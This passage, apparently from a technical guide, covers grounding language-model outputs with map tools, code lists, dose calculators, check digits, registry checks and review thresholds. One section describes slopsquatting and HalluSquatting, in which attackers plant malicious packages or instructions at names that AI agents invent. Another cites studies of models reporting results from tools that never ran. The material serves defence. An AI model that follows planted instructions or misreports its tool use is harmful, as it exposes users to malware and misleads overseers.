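Without tools, more reasoning barely improved Luna's score. At the high setting it scored 4.3%, took 28 seconds per question instead of the 6 it took at the low setting, and cost 74 cents per thousand questions instead of 19. Adding tools at the low setting raised the cost from 19 cents to 42 and the time per question by 0.2 seconds.

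#### How the tools work

Suppose someone asks which pharmacies are within a ten-minute walk of an address. The model answers in three steps:

1. It sends the address to the geocoding tool, which returns a ranked list of matches. Each has a handle, a short identifier that stands for the place.
2. It sends the chosen handle to a second tool, which works out the area within ten minutes' walk and returns a handle for that area.
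3. It sends the second handle to a search tool with a filter for pharmacies.

If the model passes a handle between steps instead of writing out a coordinate or the outline of an area, it can't drop a minus sign. A pipeline can also store the handle in the record and have code fill in the latitude.

Each tool performs one operation. The search tool accepts a handle or a coordinate but doesn't look up names. If the address can't be found, the failure therefore appears at the first step, and the model can try again. A tool that did everything might have returned a convincing list of pharmacies around the wrong address.

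The tools also reject impossible coordinates, nonexistent handles and conflicting options, and each error message includes instructions for fixing the call. This seems to work, since a MiniMax model that averaged 0.60 failed calls per question still scored 99.7%.

Handles can reduce accuracy when the model needs to read what they stand for. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents that had run a simulation received a pointer to its report instead of the report itself. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points. The GPT models tended to skip the report and answer from a file they had written themselves. Telling GPT-5.2 that the report was authoritative restored its accuracy. A handle is therefore best for a value that the model only has to pass on, such as a position.

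#### Two rival toolsets

Choudhary and colleagues also gave Luna two other open-source toolsets for the same map data:

| Toolset | Operations with no tool of their own | Score | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limo | none | 99.3% | 2.66 |
| a-tsitanov's osm_mcp | routes, directions, pairs | 75.8% | 4.10 |
| NERVsystems' osmmcp | directions, nearest places, pairs | 50.8% | 5.32 |

Both rivals, osm_mcp and osmmcp, did well at geocoding and reverse geocoding. They lost most of their points on tasks where they lacked a tool and Luna had to combine several simpler ones. Luna got no routes right with osm_mcp and no pairs right with osmmcp.

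A missing tool doesn't always make the model fail, though. Without tools for routes, directions or pairs, osm_mcp scored zero on routes. But it averaged 75.8% over all seven operations, so it must have averaged at least 65% on directions and pairs. It lets the model write its own database queries, and a query can presumably work out a compass direction, but finding the shortest way through a street network takes a routing program.

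The comparison gives Limo an advantage. The same team built the toolset and the benchmark, and Limo has a tool for everything the benchmark tests. The correct answers come from the same map data, geocoder and routing program that Limo uses. A building in the wrong place on the map would count as right, and a rival with a different routing program could lose points for a slightly different route. The 99.3% is good evidence that a cheap model can operate well-designed tools, but little evidence of how accurate the map is. A builder who only needs to geocode addresses could reasonably use any of the three.

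The test is also small, with one city, ten questions per operation and three runs of each. Every place in it was in the database, so it doesn't cover cases like the colonial land grants and the web searches for unpublished statistics, where lookups made some answers worse.

### Choosing codes from a list

A model relies less on memory when it chooses codes from search results. A pipeline can reduce that reliance further by having the model pick only a description and having a program supply the matching identifier. In *H-DDx* (2025), a method for scoring diagnoses, GPT-4o sees 15 candidate disease names without their codes and returns one name, and a program finds the ICD-10 code. The model never writes the identifier, so it can't attach the wrong one to the right disease.

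Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations*, measured how much search results help GPT-4o match 1,820 signs of neurological disease to the Human Phenotype Ontology. Their search used embeddings, which represent phrases as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar phrases. GPT-4o got 62% right from memory, and most of its errors were suitable terms with the wrong identifier. The first search result was right 69% of the time. When GPT-4o chose from the top 20 results, it got 85% right, and longer lists didn't help.

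The search and the model make different mistakes, so they work well together. For "pale fundi" (the fundus is the back of the eye), the closest match by embedding was "pale eyelashes", but GPT-3.5 chose "depigmented fundus" from further down the list.

Eryılmaz, Arzideh and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models*, used the method to correct codes that a model had written for synthetic German hospital letters generated from real patient records. A program retrieved ten candidates for each code and a smaller model picked one. The F1 score rose from 0.73 to 0.87 for full diagnosis codes, from 0.63 to 0.73 for procedures and from 0.85 to 0.92 for drugs.

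Only the gain for procedures is well supported. Elsewhere, the paper reports scores for the uncorrected model of 0.84 for diagnoses and 0.94 for drugs, which would leave a small gain for diagnoses and a small loss for drugs. The system also keeps the model's recalled code whenever the best search result is a weak match. That may be better than forcing a bad choice, but the record should mark the code as recalled.

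Newer models have made recall more competitive. Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues (2026), in *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, tested several methods on 1,511 short diagnoses in Russian, scoring only the first three characters of each code:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| First choice of a small trained program | 74.3% |
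| Qwen3.5-122B picks from the program's top ten | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol from memory | 81.0% |
| Combined system, with Qwen used for 32% of cases | 83.2% |

The right code was among the ten candidates 93.05% of the time, so no model choosing from the list could have scored higher. Qwen got 19.6% of the cases wrong. In about 7% of all cases the right code wasn't on the list, and in another 12.6% it was listed but Qwen picked a different one. A better search alone would have fixed only about a third of the errors.

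One version of the system called Qwen only when a small program predicted that it would help, and otherwise kept the first candidate. That version scored 82.1%, against 80.4% for calling Qwen every time, so on the easier cases Qwen must have replaced more right answers than wrong ones.

Lookups may still be useful despite the result for GPT-5.6-Sol. Kopanichuk and colleagues didn't give it the list, so nobody knows how much it would have gained, and three-character categories are much easier to remember than full codes. But in the primary-care benchmark by Anjos de Almeida and colleagues, models rarely declined to choose when nothing on the list fitted.

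### Calculating doses with a program

For a dose, the model extracts the inputs and a tested program calculates the result. *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (2025) reports that purpose-built calculators cut the share of wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based models and from 88% to 16% for Llama models. In the system by Zhong, Luo and colleagues, the small model that extracts the inputs got 69.5% of answers right when it also produced the result, and 86.7% when the calculator programs produced it.

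A builder has to decide who writes the program. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, compared three options on 440 cases from MedCalc-Bench, with the formula and the right inputs supplied each time. The two models were open ones from 2024:

| Who does the calculation | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The model does the arithmetic | 83.6% | 91.5% |
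| The model writes a new program for each case | 84.2% | 98.6% |
| A library of hand-written calculators | 100% | 100% |

The library still got about 97% right when the models had to find the inputs in the patient's notes. But it covered only 22 of the benchmark's 55 calculators and gave no answer for the rest. Those 22 are among the simpler ones and include no scores that add up points for symptoms. When the larger model had to recall the formula and find the inputs before writing its program, it got only 57.6% of the same 440 cases right. Running code prevents arithmetic errors, but the answer can still be wrong if the model misremembers the formula.

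Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend using a verified library where one exists, running a model-written program where none does, and returning no answer where neither can be trusted. Most pipelines reuse the same few formulas, so writing those by hand is probably worthwhile.

Putting the rule in the prompt is a poor substitute for coding it in a program. In *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care*, Bizer, Garcia Valencia and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 a hospital's rule for adjusting tacrolimus, a drug that stops the body from rejecting a transplanted kidney. The inputs were clean numbers for the drug's level in the blood, the current dose and the target range. GPT-4 broke the rule in 27.1% of 288 simulated cases. A stricter prompt cut this to 8.3%, and cut potentially harmful errors from 13.9% to 1.0%.

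A current model would surely do better, but a short program would follow the rule every time. Writing the program would also have exposed a gap in the rule. In ten cases the rule required 3.6 to 3.9 mg a day, but doses go up in steps of 0.5 mg, so no available dose was in that range.

### Errors that survive grounding

#### The wrong item or the wrong input

LimoBench's other 12 questions describe places the way people do, such as "the barbershop next to Fresh Thyme". Luna scored 95.8% on these at the low reasoning setting. Across all settings it missed three of 108 attempts. In two of those it used the wrong branch of Starbucks, so the map tools worked correctly from the wrong starting point. Luna made no mistakes at the high setting, so extra reasoning may be worth using when the model has to work out which place somebody means. With so few questions, though, the difference could be luck.

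Models can also choose the wrong calculator. Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, tested language models and people on choosing the right medical calculator for a given situation. OpenAI's o1 got 66.0% of 100 questions right, while two people averaged 79.5%. A pipeline with a fixed set of fields can avoid this by tying each field to one calculator in code.

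Wrong inputs are harder to avoid. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues saw a model put a patient's heart rate where the formula needed the breathing rate. Both are counts per minute, so the calculator could not detect the mistake from the units.

#### A faulty or outdated source

Calculators written by a model need testing like any other software. *AgentMD* (2025) describes a system that wrote over 2,000 medical calculators from research abstracts. A sample of 100 passed 91.6% of the unit tests, which are small checks with known answers. In a study by Zhong, Luo and colleagues, programs written by GPT-5.5 gave the right result in 94.9% of cases given perfect inputs. Without published rules to work from and a round of testing and repair, the figure was 74.5%.

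The testing used eight random examples per calculator, too few to reach every branch of the code, and did not reveal the mix-up between cortisone and hydrocortisone. A builder who tests a steroid converter should try every steroid on its list at least once.

A correct program can also go out of date. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues found that current guidelines had replaced the formulas in four of the 55 MedCalc-Bench calculators. The benchmark still counts the old formulas as correct, so a good score on it wouldn't reveal the problem. Hospital directories and code lists also go out of date. Storing the source's version and date with each value at least lets someone find the affected records later.

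Some agents keep their own store of facts from earlier sessions, and those facts can go stale too. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) added outdated records to several such stores and found a statistically significant harm in one. In 55 of the harder episodes, the agent had retrieved text containing the latest correct value, but it acted on that value in only 30.

#### The model ignores the tool

*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, examined calculations where models did worse with tools than without. GPT-5.1 had 54 such cases, and in 24 of them it never called a tool. Gemini 3 Pro had 44, and in 13 of them the tool returned the right value but the model submitted a different one. An old interface that discarded GPT-5.1's reasoning between calls may have caused part of its trouble.

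A model may report a result from a tool that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs that ended in a wrong answer and found this at rates from 0% to 42.5% across 13 mostly older models. The surrounding software partly caused this. Commercial models made no tool call in 469 of these runs, but in 462 of those the model had written a tool request and its final answer in the same reply. The software read the final answer first and ended the run before the tool could start. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs with this software, but in 93.5% when it used the standard interface for tool calls.

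In a pipeline that fills known fields, code can run the geocoder on every place name and the calculator on every set of inputs, then write the results straight into the record. This prevents the model from skipping a call or changing a number.

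## Checking values before another system uses them

Even when code runs every lookup and calculation, the model still picks out the place name and the inputs, so some finished records will be wrong. A pipeline can catch many of these errors before the next program uses the record. The fastest checks take a fraction of a second, so it makes sense to run them on every value and save the slower ones for values that pass.

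| Check, from cheap to costly | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Missing digits, letters in a number | Any wrong value of the right shape |
| Check digit | Most miscopied and invented numbers | Valid numbers that belong to someone else |
| Existence in the registry | Invented and retired codes | Real codes for the wrong thing |
| Identifier and label agree | A code attached to the wrong name | A matching pair that doesn't fit the case |
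| Plausible range | Tenfold slips, flipped signs | Errors within the range |
| Consistency between fields | A hospital 500 km from the patient | Wrong values that fit together |
| Presence in the source text | Invented values in fields the model should copy | A value copied from the wrong line |
| A second model | Some misreadings | Errors that both models make |
| A person | Misjudgements that no rule covers | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |

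### Check digits

A format check confirms only that a value has the right length and characters. Many numbering systems also include a check digit, usually the last one, which depends on all the others. Payment cards use the Luhn formula. It works from right to left, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10. Take the account number 419028:

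| Digit | 4 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Result | 8 | 1 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Subtract 9 if above 9 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The total is 30, so the number passes. If a model miscopies the 1 as a 7, the total becomes 36 and the number fails.

The formula catches every error in a single digit. In the doubled positions, the digits 0 to 9 become 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which are all different. Changing one digit therefore always moves the total by between 1 and 9, which isn't enough to reach another multiple of 10. But about one in ten randomly invented wrong numbers passes, because exactly one of the ten possible last digits is valid for any first five digits.

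Swapping two neighbouring digits usually changes the total, but swapping a 9 and a 0 doesn't, so 410928 passes too. A string of zeros also passes because it adds up to zero, and models sometimes fill a required field with zeros. A script has to check the length separately, since dropping a leading zero doesn't change the total. It should also never "repair" a number by recalculating its last digit, because that would make an invented number pass.

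Check digits are good at catching codes that models invent. SNOMED CT is a vocabulary of clinical terms whose identifiers end in a check digit. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 assign SNOMED CT codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. When the models had no search results to choose from, 11% to 19% of the codes they wrote did not exist in the American edition. Of the distinct nonexistent codes, 96% to 99% broke the format rules, mostly because the check digit was wrong. (The paper's conclusion puts this share at about a third, but its tables contradict that.) Random numbers would fail the check only about 90% of the time, so many of the invented codes may be real ones with a single wrong digit.

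Codes that exist but are wrong are a bigger problem. When Born and colleagues told the models which phrases to code, only 35% to 52% of the real codes they returned were right. The true figures may be higher, because the answer key came largely from software that the researchers' company sells. But they would have to be much higher for these codes to be safe to use unchecked.

### Existence and labels

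An existence check looks up the identifier in its registry. It should distinguish "not found" from "no response" and confirm that the entry is still active. Roughly 4% of the distinct codes in the SNOMED CT test were real but retired, and a simple search would accept them because the vocabulary's release files still list retired codes.

People who curate biological databases use a stricter check, in which the model must give both an identifier and its official label, and code confirms that they match. LinkML's *Anti-Hallucination Guardrails*, a guide for users of a data-modelling toolkit, describes three tests that every pair must pass:

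1. The identifier exists.
2. It is of a kind that the field allows.
3. The label matches the official one.

In the guide's example, a model writes GO:0005515 with the label "DNA binding". The identifier is a real entry in the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what genes do, but it stands for "protein binding", so the code rejects the pair. Even with the right label, the code would reject GO:0005515 in a field reserved for biological processes, because the ontology classes protein binding as a molecular function.

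AI4Curation's *How to Make Identifiers Hallucination-Resistant* applies the method to genes, chemicals and publications. For example, a model that cites a paper has to give both the paper's database number and its title. The guide warns that the method is harder to use where identifiers are less standardized, change quickly or have no registry that programs can query. Neither guide measures how many errors the method prevents. The method should work well on errors like those GPT-4o made with phenotype terms, many of which had a real name and the wrong number.

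The script should allow registered synonyms, because many vocabularies accept several names for one item and strict matching can reject correct answers. LinkML recommends returning the error to the model so that it can try again, and the example message includes the expected label. A model could then pass the check by changing "DNA binding" to "protein binding", so that the label matches the identifier but both have the wrong meaning. Having code look up the identifier for the model's original label is safer.

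A matching pair can also be wrong for the case, as T78.01 and its peanut label would be for the boy at the campsite.

### Registries that anyone can add to

An existence check works only if wrong identifiers stay out of the registry. This is a safe assumption for ICD-10 codes because only the maintainers can add them. But anyone can publish a software package (code that programmers install by name) on the main public registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name and an attacker has registered it, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

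Joseph Spracklen and colleagues were the first to measure invented package names on a large scale, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* reports that on average 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models also tended to invent the same names repeatedly, which makes the names predictable. Spracklen told the magazine that checking names against a master list is not enough, because a malicious package is on the list as soon as someone publishes it.

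The best commercial models have barely improved since. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected almost 200,000 responses. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names mentioned were invented, and all five models had 104 invented names in common. An earlier version of the paper reported 127 shared names, but some of those came from correct code that loads a package under a different name from the one used to install it.

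Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) gained a package within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. Researchers may have registered some of the other packages to keep attackers out. The list of shared names was accidentally public during this period, but people registered those names no more often than the rest. This comparison was small and could have detected only a large effect. More worryingly, the models still suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware.

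It can be hard to tell which existing packages are dangerous. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that run on a user's own computer, reports that a checker flagged 179 package names. About half did not exist, and the rest existed but had suspicious metadata. Some of the existing packages are probably harmless, such as "skimage", which is the name programmers type in their code to load the package scikit-image.

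In July 2026, Spira, Cohen and colleagues showed in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that AI agents face a similar danger when they download things. In an attack they called HalluSquatting, an attacker plants harmful instructions at addresses that agents invent. Agents invented addresses for popular code repositories up to 85% of the time and names for skills (add-on instructions for agents) up to 100% of the time, and different models often invented the same ones. In tests on real products, the planted instructions took effect in 20% to 65% of attempts on coding assistants and 40% to 100% of attempts on general assistants. Spira and colleagues warned the companies before publishing.

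*Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk when developers ask an agent to recommend a skill. Models also invent web addresses that seem to belong to well-known companies. Unit 42, a security research team, found 250,000 such domains that nobody had registered yet, according to TechCentral.ie's *Palo Alto Networks warns about 'phantom squatting'* (2026).

The main defence is a list of approved packages. Someone vets each package once, the list records its exact version, and the pipeline installs nothing else. If a package isn't on the list, a program can check who published it and when, and hold anything recent for review. An older package isn't necessarily safe, since some of the malicious ones were published before the models suggested them. Requests for a repository should include its full address, copied from the project's own website, so the agent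 doesn't have to guess the owner. Downloaded code should first run in an isolated environment with no passwords or access to other systems.

Registries can help by blocking package names. PyPI's rules already blocked most of the names Churilov reported to it, but anyone could still register the other 41.

### Checking coordinates

Code can check a coordinate by reverse geocoding, which means looking up what is at that location, and comparing the result with the place name or address that the record usually contains. The lookup should use a map service, since language models are poor at naming the city at a coordinate. Abbasi and colleagues asked models which Austrian state each of 840 points was in and used the map service Nominatim to mark the answers.

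A simpler check is whether the point lies in the right country or district. GBIF's *Occurrence issues and flags* lists this test among its standard checks on biodiversity records. According to GBIF's *Geospatial Filters & Issues*, a point passes the country test if it falls within the country's outline or in the zone of sea that belongs to it. Other standard checks look for impossible latitudes and longitudes, and for points at exactly 0, 0, which often means that the coordinate was missing.

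Checking that coordinates fall in the expected country would catch the lost minus sign that moved Houston to Tibet. Neither a country check nor a province check would catch GPT-4.1's confusion of Villanueva with Maicao, because both towns are in the same province. Checking against a smaller district catches smaller errors, but points in it are closer to its boundary, so slight inaccuracies cause more false alarms. Even country checks cause some. *Geospatial issues* (ahahn, 2012), a bug report, lists points in Germany that GBIF's test placed in Poland or Switzerland.

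An uncertainty radius helps avoid these false alarms. If a coordinate with a radius of 8.2 km lies 3 km outside the stated district, the true location could easily be inside, so the test is inconclusive. If it lies 30 km outside, the program should reject it.

Default points need their own check, because a test for the right country would miss the Kansas farm, which is well inside the United States. rOpenSci, which publishes software for scientists, offers tests for coordinates that match the centre of a country or province, a capital city or a museum that holds specimens. Counting how often each coordinate appears also helps, because a default point will turn up unusually often.

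### Checking doses

A dose check compares the dose with limits for the patient's weight and age. Suppose the drug reference allows 10 to 15 mg per kg for the 12 kg child in the worked dose. The permitted range is then 120 to 180 mg. The liquid contains 24 mg per mL, so a program can convert each volume back into a dose:

| Volume written | Dose | Dose per kg | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 mL | 180 mg | 15 mg | Passes |
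| 7.53 mL | 180.7 mg | 15.06 mg | Slightly too high |
| 75 mL | 1,800 mg | 150 mg | Far too high |
| 0.0075 mL | 0.18 mg | 0.015 mg | Far too low |
| 3.6 mL | 86.4 mg | 7.2 mg | Too low |

The second volume is harmless, so the upper limit needs a margin. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, a study of infusions for newborns, multiplied the highest usual dose by 1.1 to leave room for rounding. The same multiplier would raise the limit here to 198 mg.

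The check should not rely on the model's inputs. It catches the 3.6 mL dose only because it takes the concentration from the bottle's label. With the model's mistaken concentration of 250 mg per 5 mL, the program would calculate 180 mg and accept it. A wrong weight can be even harder to notice. The child weighs about 26.5 pounds, and if the model recorded this as 26.5 kg, the dose and its limits would more than double together. A growth chart would reveal the mistake, because the child is a toddler and 26.5 kg is a typical weight for an eight-year-old.

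Dose limits also have to vary with age, because newborns clear many drugs more slowly than older children. Each drug needs a maximum dose in milligrams, since a dose per kg that is right for a small child could exceed the adult maximum in a heavy teenager.

#### What happens to dose alerts

Hospitals have long used dose limits, and clinicians override most of the alerts these limits trigger. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts of all kinds. In the studies that covered dose alerts, clinicians overrode 82% to 97% of them, and expert reviewers considered 44% to 89% of the overrides appropriate. Many of the alerts were therefore unnecessary, but clinicians also dismissed some that they should have acted on, including more than half of all dose alerts in the study with the worst results.

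A limit has much more effect when nobody can override it. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.7 million infusions from 2014 to 2020. Staff overrode 93% of alerts from soft limits, which allow the infusion to continue. Hard limits, which block it, caused far fewer alerts but accounted for 68% of corrections. That share is high partly because the researchers, who work for the pump maker Baxter, counted every hard-limit alert as a correction.

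In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that reminders at a Shanghai hospital stopped 1% of the prescriptions they flagged. Warnings, which required doctors to revise the prescription or give a reason, stopped 54%, and mandatory blocks stopped 97%. The hospital may have reserved blocks for the clearest errors, which would explain part of the difference.

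Hard limits can also block values that are not errors. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* examined 20 attempts to exceed a hard limit in a neonatal unit. Fifteen were real discrepancies, and the other five may have been staff filling the pump's tubing quickly before use.

Well-chosen rules can keep overrides low. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* describes a short set of rules, many of them about dosage, that produced 18,666 alerts from 2.7 million orders. Doctors overrode only 15% of the alerts. One rule about the fluid used to dissolve a drug caused 44% of the overrides, and without it the override rate would have been 9%. Builders should check each rule's override rate and fix or remove rules that people almost always reject.

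A rule that rarely raises an alert may also be faulty. The Shanghai hospital's rule for a nasal spray flagged two to four prescriptions a month until pharmacists revised the dose limits for children. The following month it flagged 3,022.

An alert that doesn't stop the record is useless in a pipeline because nobody reads it. The check should block a record with an extreme dose and hold one with a slightly unusual dose until someone decides what to do with it. Some hospital safeguards won't work on a model. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a children's prescribing system that makes doctors type an out-of-range dose a second time, which catches typing errors, but a model would probably write the same number again.

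### Consistency and source text

Consistency rules compare values within a record. For example, the receiving hospital should be within reach of the patient's coordinates, and the age should match the date of birth. These rules often miss errors that replace a value with another of the same type, such as a different hospital in the same town.

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) tested formal rules on the work of AI agents that query databases. One set of rules, written by a language model, caught 25.7% of changes in meaning and 17.2% of swaps between items of the same type. It also wrongly flagged more correct items than any other set. Rules written by experts can be wrong too. The official rules for UniProt, a large protein database, define one property as a decimal number, but all 139 of its values are whole numbers.

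If a value should have been copied from a source, code can check that it appears there. When the same value occurs several times in a note, perhaps as an old dose and a new one, the model also has to show which occurrence it used. When Born and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the character position of each phrase, only 2% of its answers were right. When they asked instead for the phrase and its occurrence, such as the third "hypertension", and had code work out the position, 68% were right. This check doesn't show whether the model chose the right occurrence, so a correctly copied old dose would still pass.

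### A second model

A second model can compare the record with the source and may detect an outdated dose. This helps only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

Models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model judged another, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

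Adding more models doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge such things as whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes they were worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, and the best single model roughly matched or beat the whole panel. These were hard questions that people often disagree about, so models checking a copied account number would surely do better.

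How often models fail on the same questions also depends on the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that in one comparison, all 17 models failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics questions. In another, with 52 models and 130 graduate-level science questions, each question was answered correctly by at least one model.

Many builders choose a second model from a different company to avoid shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models, mostly by reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. Two models that are often wrong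 will sometimes be wrong together by chance, so the second model's accuracy usually matters more than which company made it.

The builder can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking both models to judge a statement and its opposite, such as "the dose is above 100 mg" and "the dose is 100 mg or less". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. The test misses cases where both models consistently choose the wrong statement, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

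### Two checks in a row

If 300 of 10,000 records are wrong, a first check that catches 60% of the errors finds 180 and leaves 120. A second check that catches 80% of the remaining errors finds 96 and leaves 24.

This result assumes that the second check is as good at catching the errors the first one missed as it is at catching errors in general. If the checks tend to miss the same errors, more get through. With m₁ and m₂ as the shares of errors that each check misses and ρ as the correlation between their misses, the formula from Gorbett and colleagues gives

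share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ is 0.4 and m₂ is 0.2:

| Correlation | Errors that both checks miss | Wrong records left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 24 |
| 0.26 (models from different families) | 13% | 39 |
| 0.36 (models from the same family) | 15% | 45 |
| 0.61 (the highest possible here) | 20% | 60 |

In the last row, the second check catches only half of the 120 errors that the first check missed, although it catches 80% of errors when tested alone. A builder should therefore test the second check on errors that the first one missed. Replacing one of the models with a different kind of check, such as a registry lookup, should reduce the number of errors that both checks miss.

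Both checks will also reject some correct records. If each rejects 1% of them, the chain with independent checks stops 193 correct records along with 276 wrong ones. Someone then has to work out which of the 469 are correct.

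## Deciding what passes automatically and what goes to a person

Some records that pass every automatic check are still wrong. A person could review them all, but that would cancel most of the pipeline's savings. The builder therefore has to set a minimum probability of being correct for values that skip review. That minimum depends on how much a review costs and how serious an error would be.

### The passing rule

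Let p be the calibrated probability that a value is right. Suppose that a review costs R and always catches an error, and that an unnoticed error costs L. Passing the value without review costs (1 − p) × L on average, and reviewing it costs R. Passing is cheaper when

p > 1 − R/L

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $500, the threshold for passing a value automatically is a 1 − 2/500, or 99.6%, probability that it is right. Passing a value that is 98% likely to be right costs $10 on average, five times the price of a review.

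Review costs vary widely. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* that coding specialists in Taiwan need an average of 22 minutes per inpatient record. At $30 an hour, that is $11 per record, which would lower the threshold to 97.8% for the same $500 error. In their 13-week trial with ten specialists, AI suggestions cut coding time without reducing accuracy. Cheaper reviews raise the threshold, so a team with better review tools should send more values to people.

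If the next program acts on a whole record, the rule should apply to the whole record. If errors are independent, a record with ten fields that are each 99.6% likely to be right is only about 96% likely to have no errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore bases its rule on the probability that all the critical facts in a document are right. It also limits the share of documents sent for review to what the reviewers can handle. If no threshold meets all the limits, the system isn't fit to run unsupervised, and nobody should relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

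### How much evidence a threshold needs

By the 3/n upper bound used earlier for copied account numbers, a builder needs about 3L/R labelled cases without a single error to show that the error rate is below R/L:

| Cost of an error | Threshold with a $2 review | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 90% | 30 |
| $500 | 99.6% | 750 |
| $50,000 | 99.996% | 75,000 |

If one error appears among the cases, the number required rises from 750 to about 1,200, and if two appear, it rises to about 1,600. A system with a true error rate of 0.2%, half of what the threshold allows, would still fail the 750-case test 78% of the time by making at least one error.

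Small tests can look more convincing than they are. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies surface defects on industrial products and sends any case with a confidence below 0.90 to a person. It passed 33 of 270 test cases automatically and classified all 33 correctly, but the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy starts at 89.4%. The threshold also wasted reviewers' time, because the system had misclassified only two of the 237 cases they had to check, both with a confidence below 0.60.

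Values from the same document tend to be wrong together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent values. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) examined 13,859 values that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from 800 receipts and found that this clustering roughly halved the effective sample size. With 750 values from documents like these, the upper bound would be nearly 0.9% instead of 0.4%.

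Gurram also shows that using the same cases to train a confidence score and to choose its threshold can let through more errors than intended. The target was an error rate of 10% among passed values, but the actual rate averaged 12.7% and exceeded the target in 95% of the trials. Using separate cases for the two steps lowered the rate to 9.2%, but the share of values passed also fell, from 42% to 27%.

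#### Separate tests for each field and group

As with conformal intervals, an acceptable average can hide a group of values that should never pass automatically. Suppose 90% of the passed values have an error rate of 0.1% and the other 10% have a rate of 2%. The overall rate is 0.29%, which is below 0.4%, but each value in the second group costs $10 on average to pass and $2 to review.

A model's accuracy can vary widely between fields in the same document. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a model extracting data from ultrasound reports got 97.3% of dates right, 92.7% of numbers and 77.3% of categories. Errors in some fields also do more harm than in others, as a wrong dose does compared with a wrong appointment time. Each field therefore needs its own threshold, as does any group within it whose error rate may differ, such as rural addresses or rare drugs.

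Testing 20 groups with 750 labelled cases each costs $30,000 at $2 a label. For a rare group, it may be cheaper to have a person review every value indefinitely, which also builds up labelled cases for testing if the group grows.

A new model version needs a new test because the same stated confidence may correspond to a different error rate. One of Gurram's methods, designed to keep the error rate within its target with 90% confidence, passed 17% of Sonnet 5's values, or 14% with a correction for clustering. On receipts from the same collection, it passed at most 0.5% of the values from Claude Haiku 4.5 or Qwen2.5-14B, whose stated confidence was much less informative. Using fewer receipts for those two models may explain part of the drop. Still, a team that switches to a cheaper model could have to send nearly every value to a person.

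### The share automated and the error rate

Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among passed values but also sends more correct values to review. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this trade-off for financial documents. The researchers work at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, where approving one misread account number can be a serious error.

Their system scores each extracted value on three kinds of evidence:

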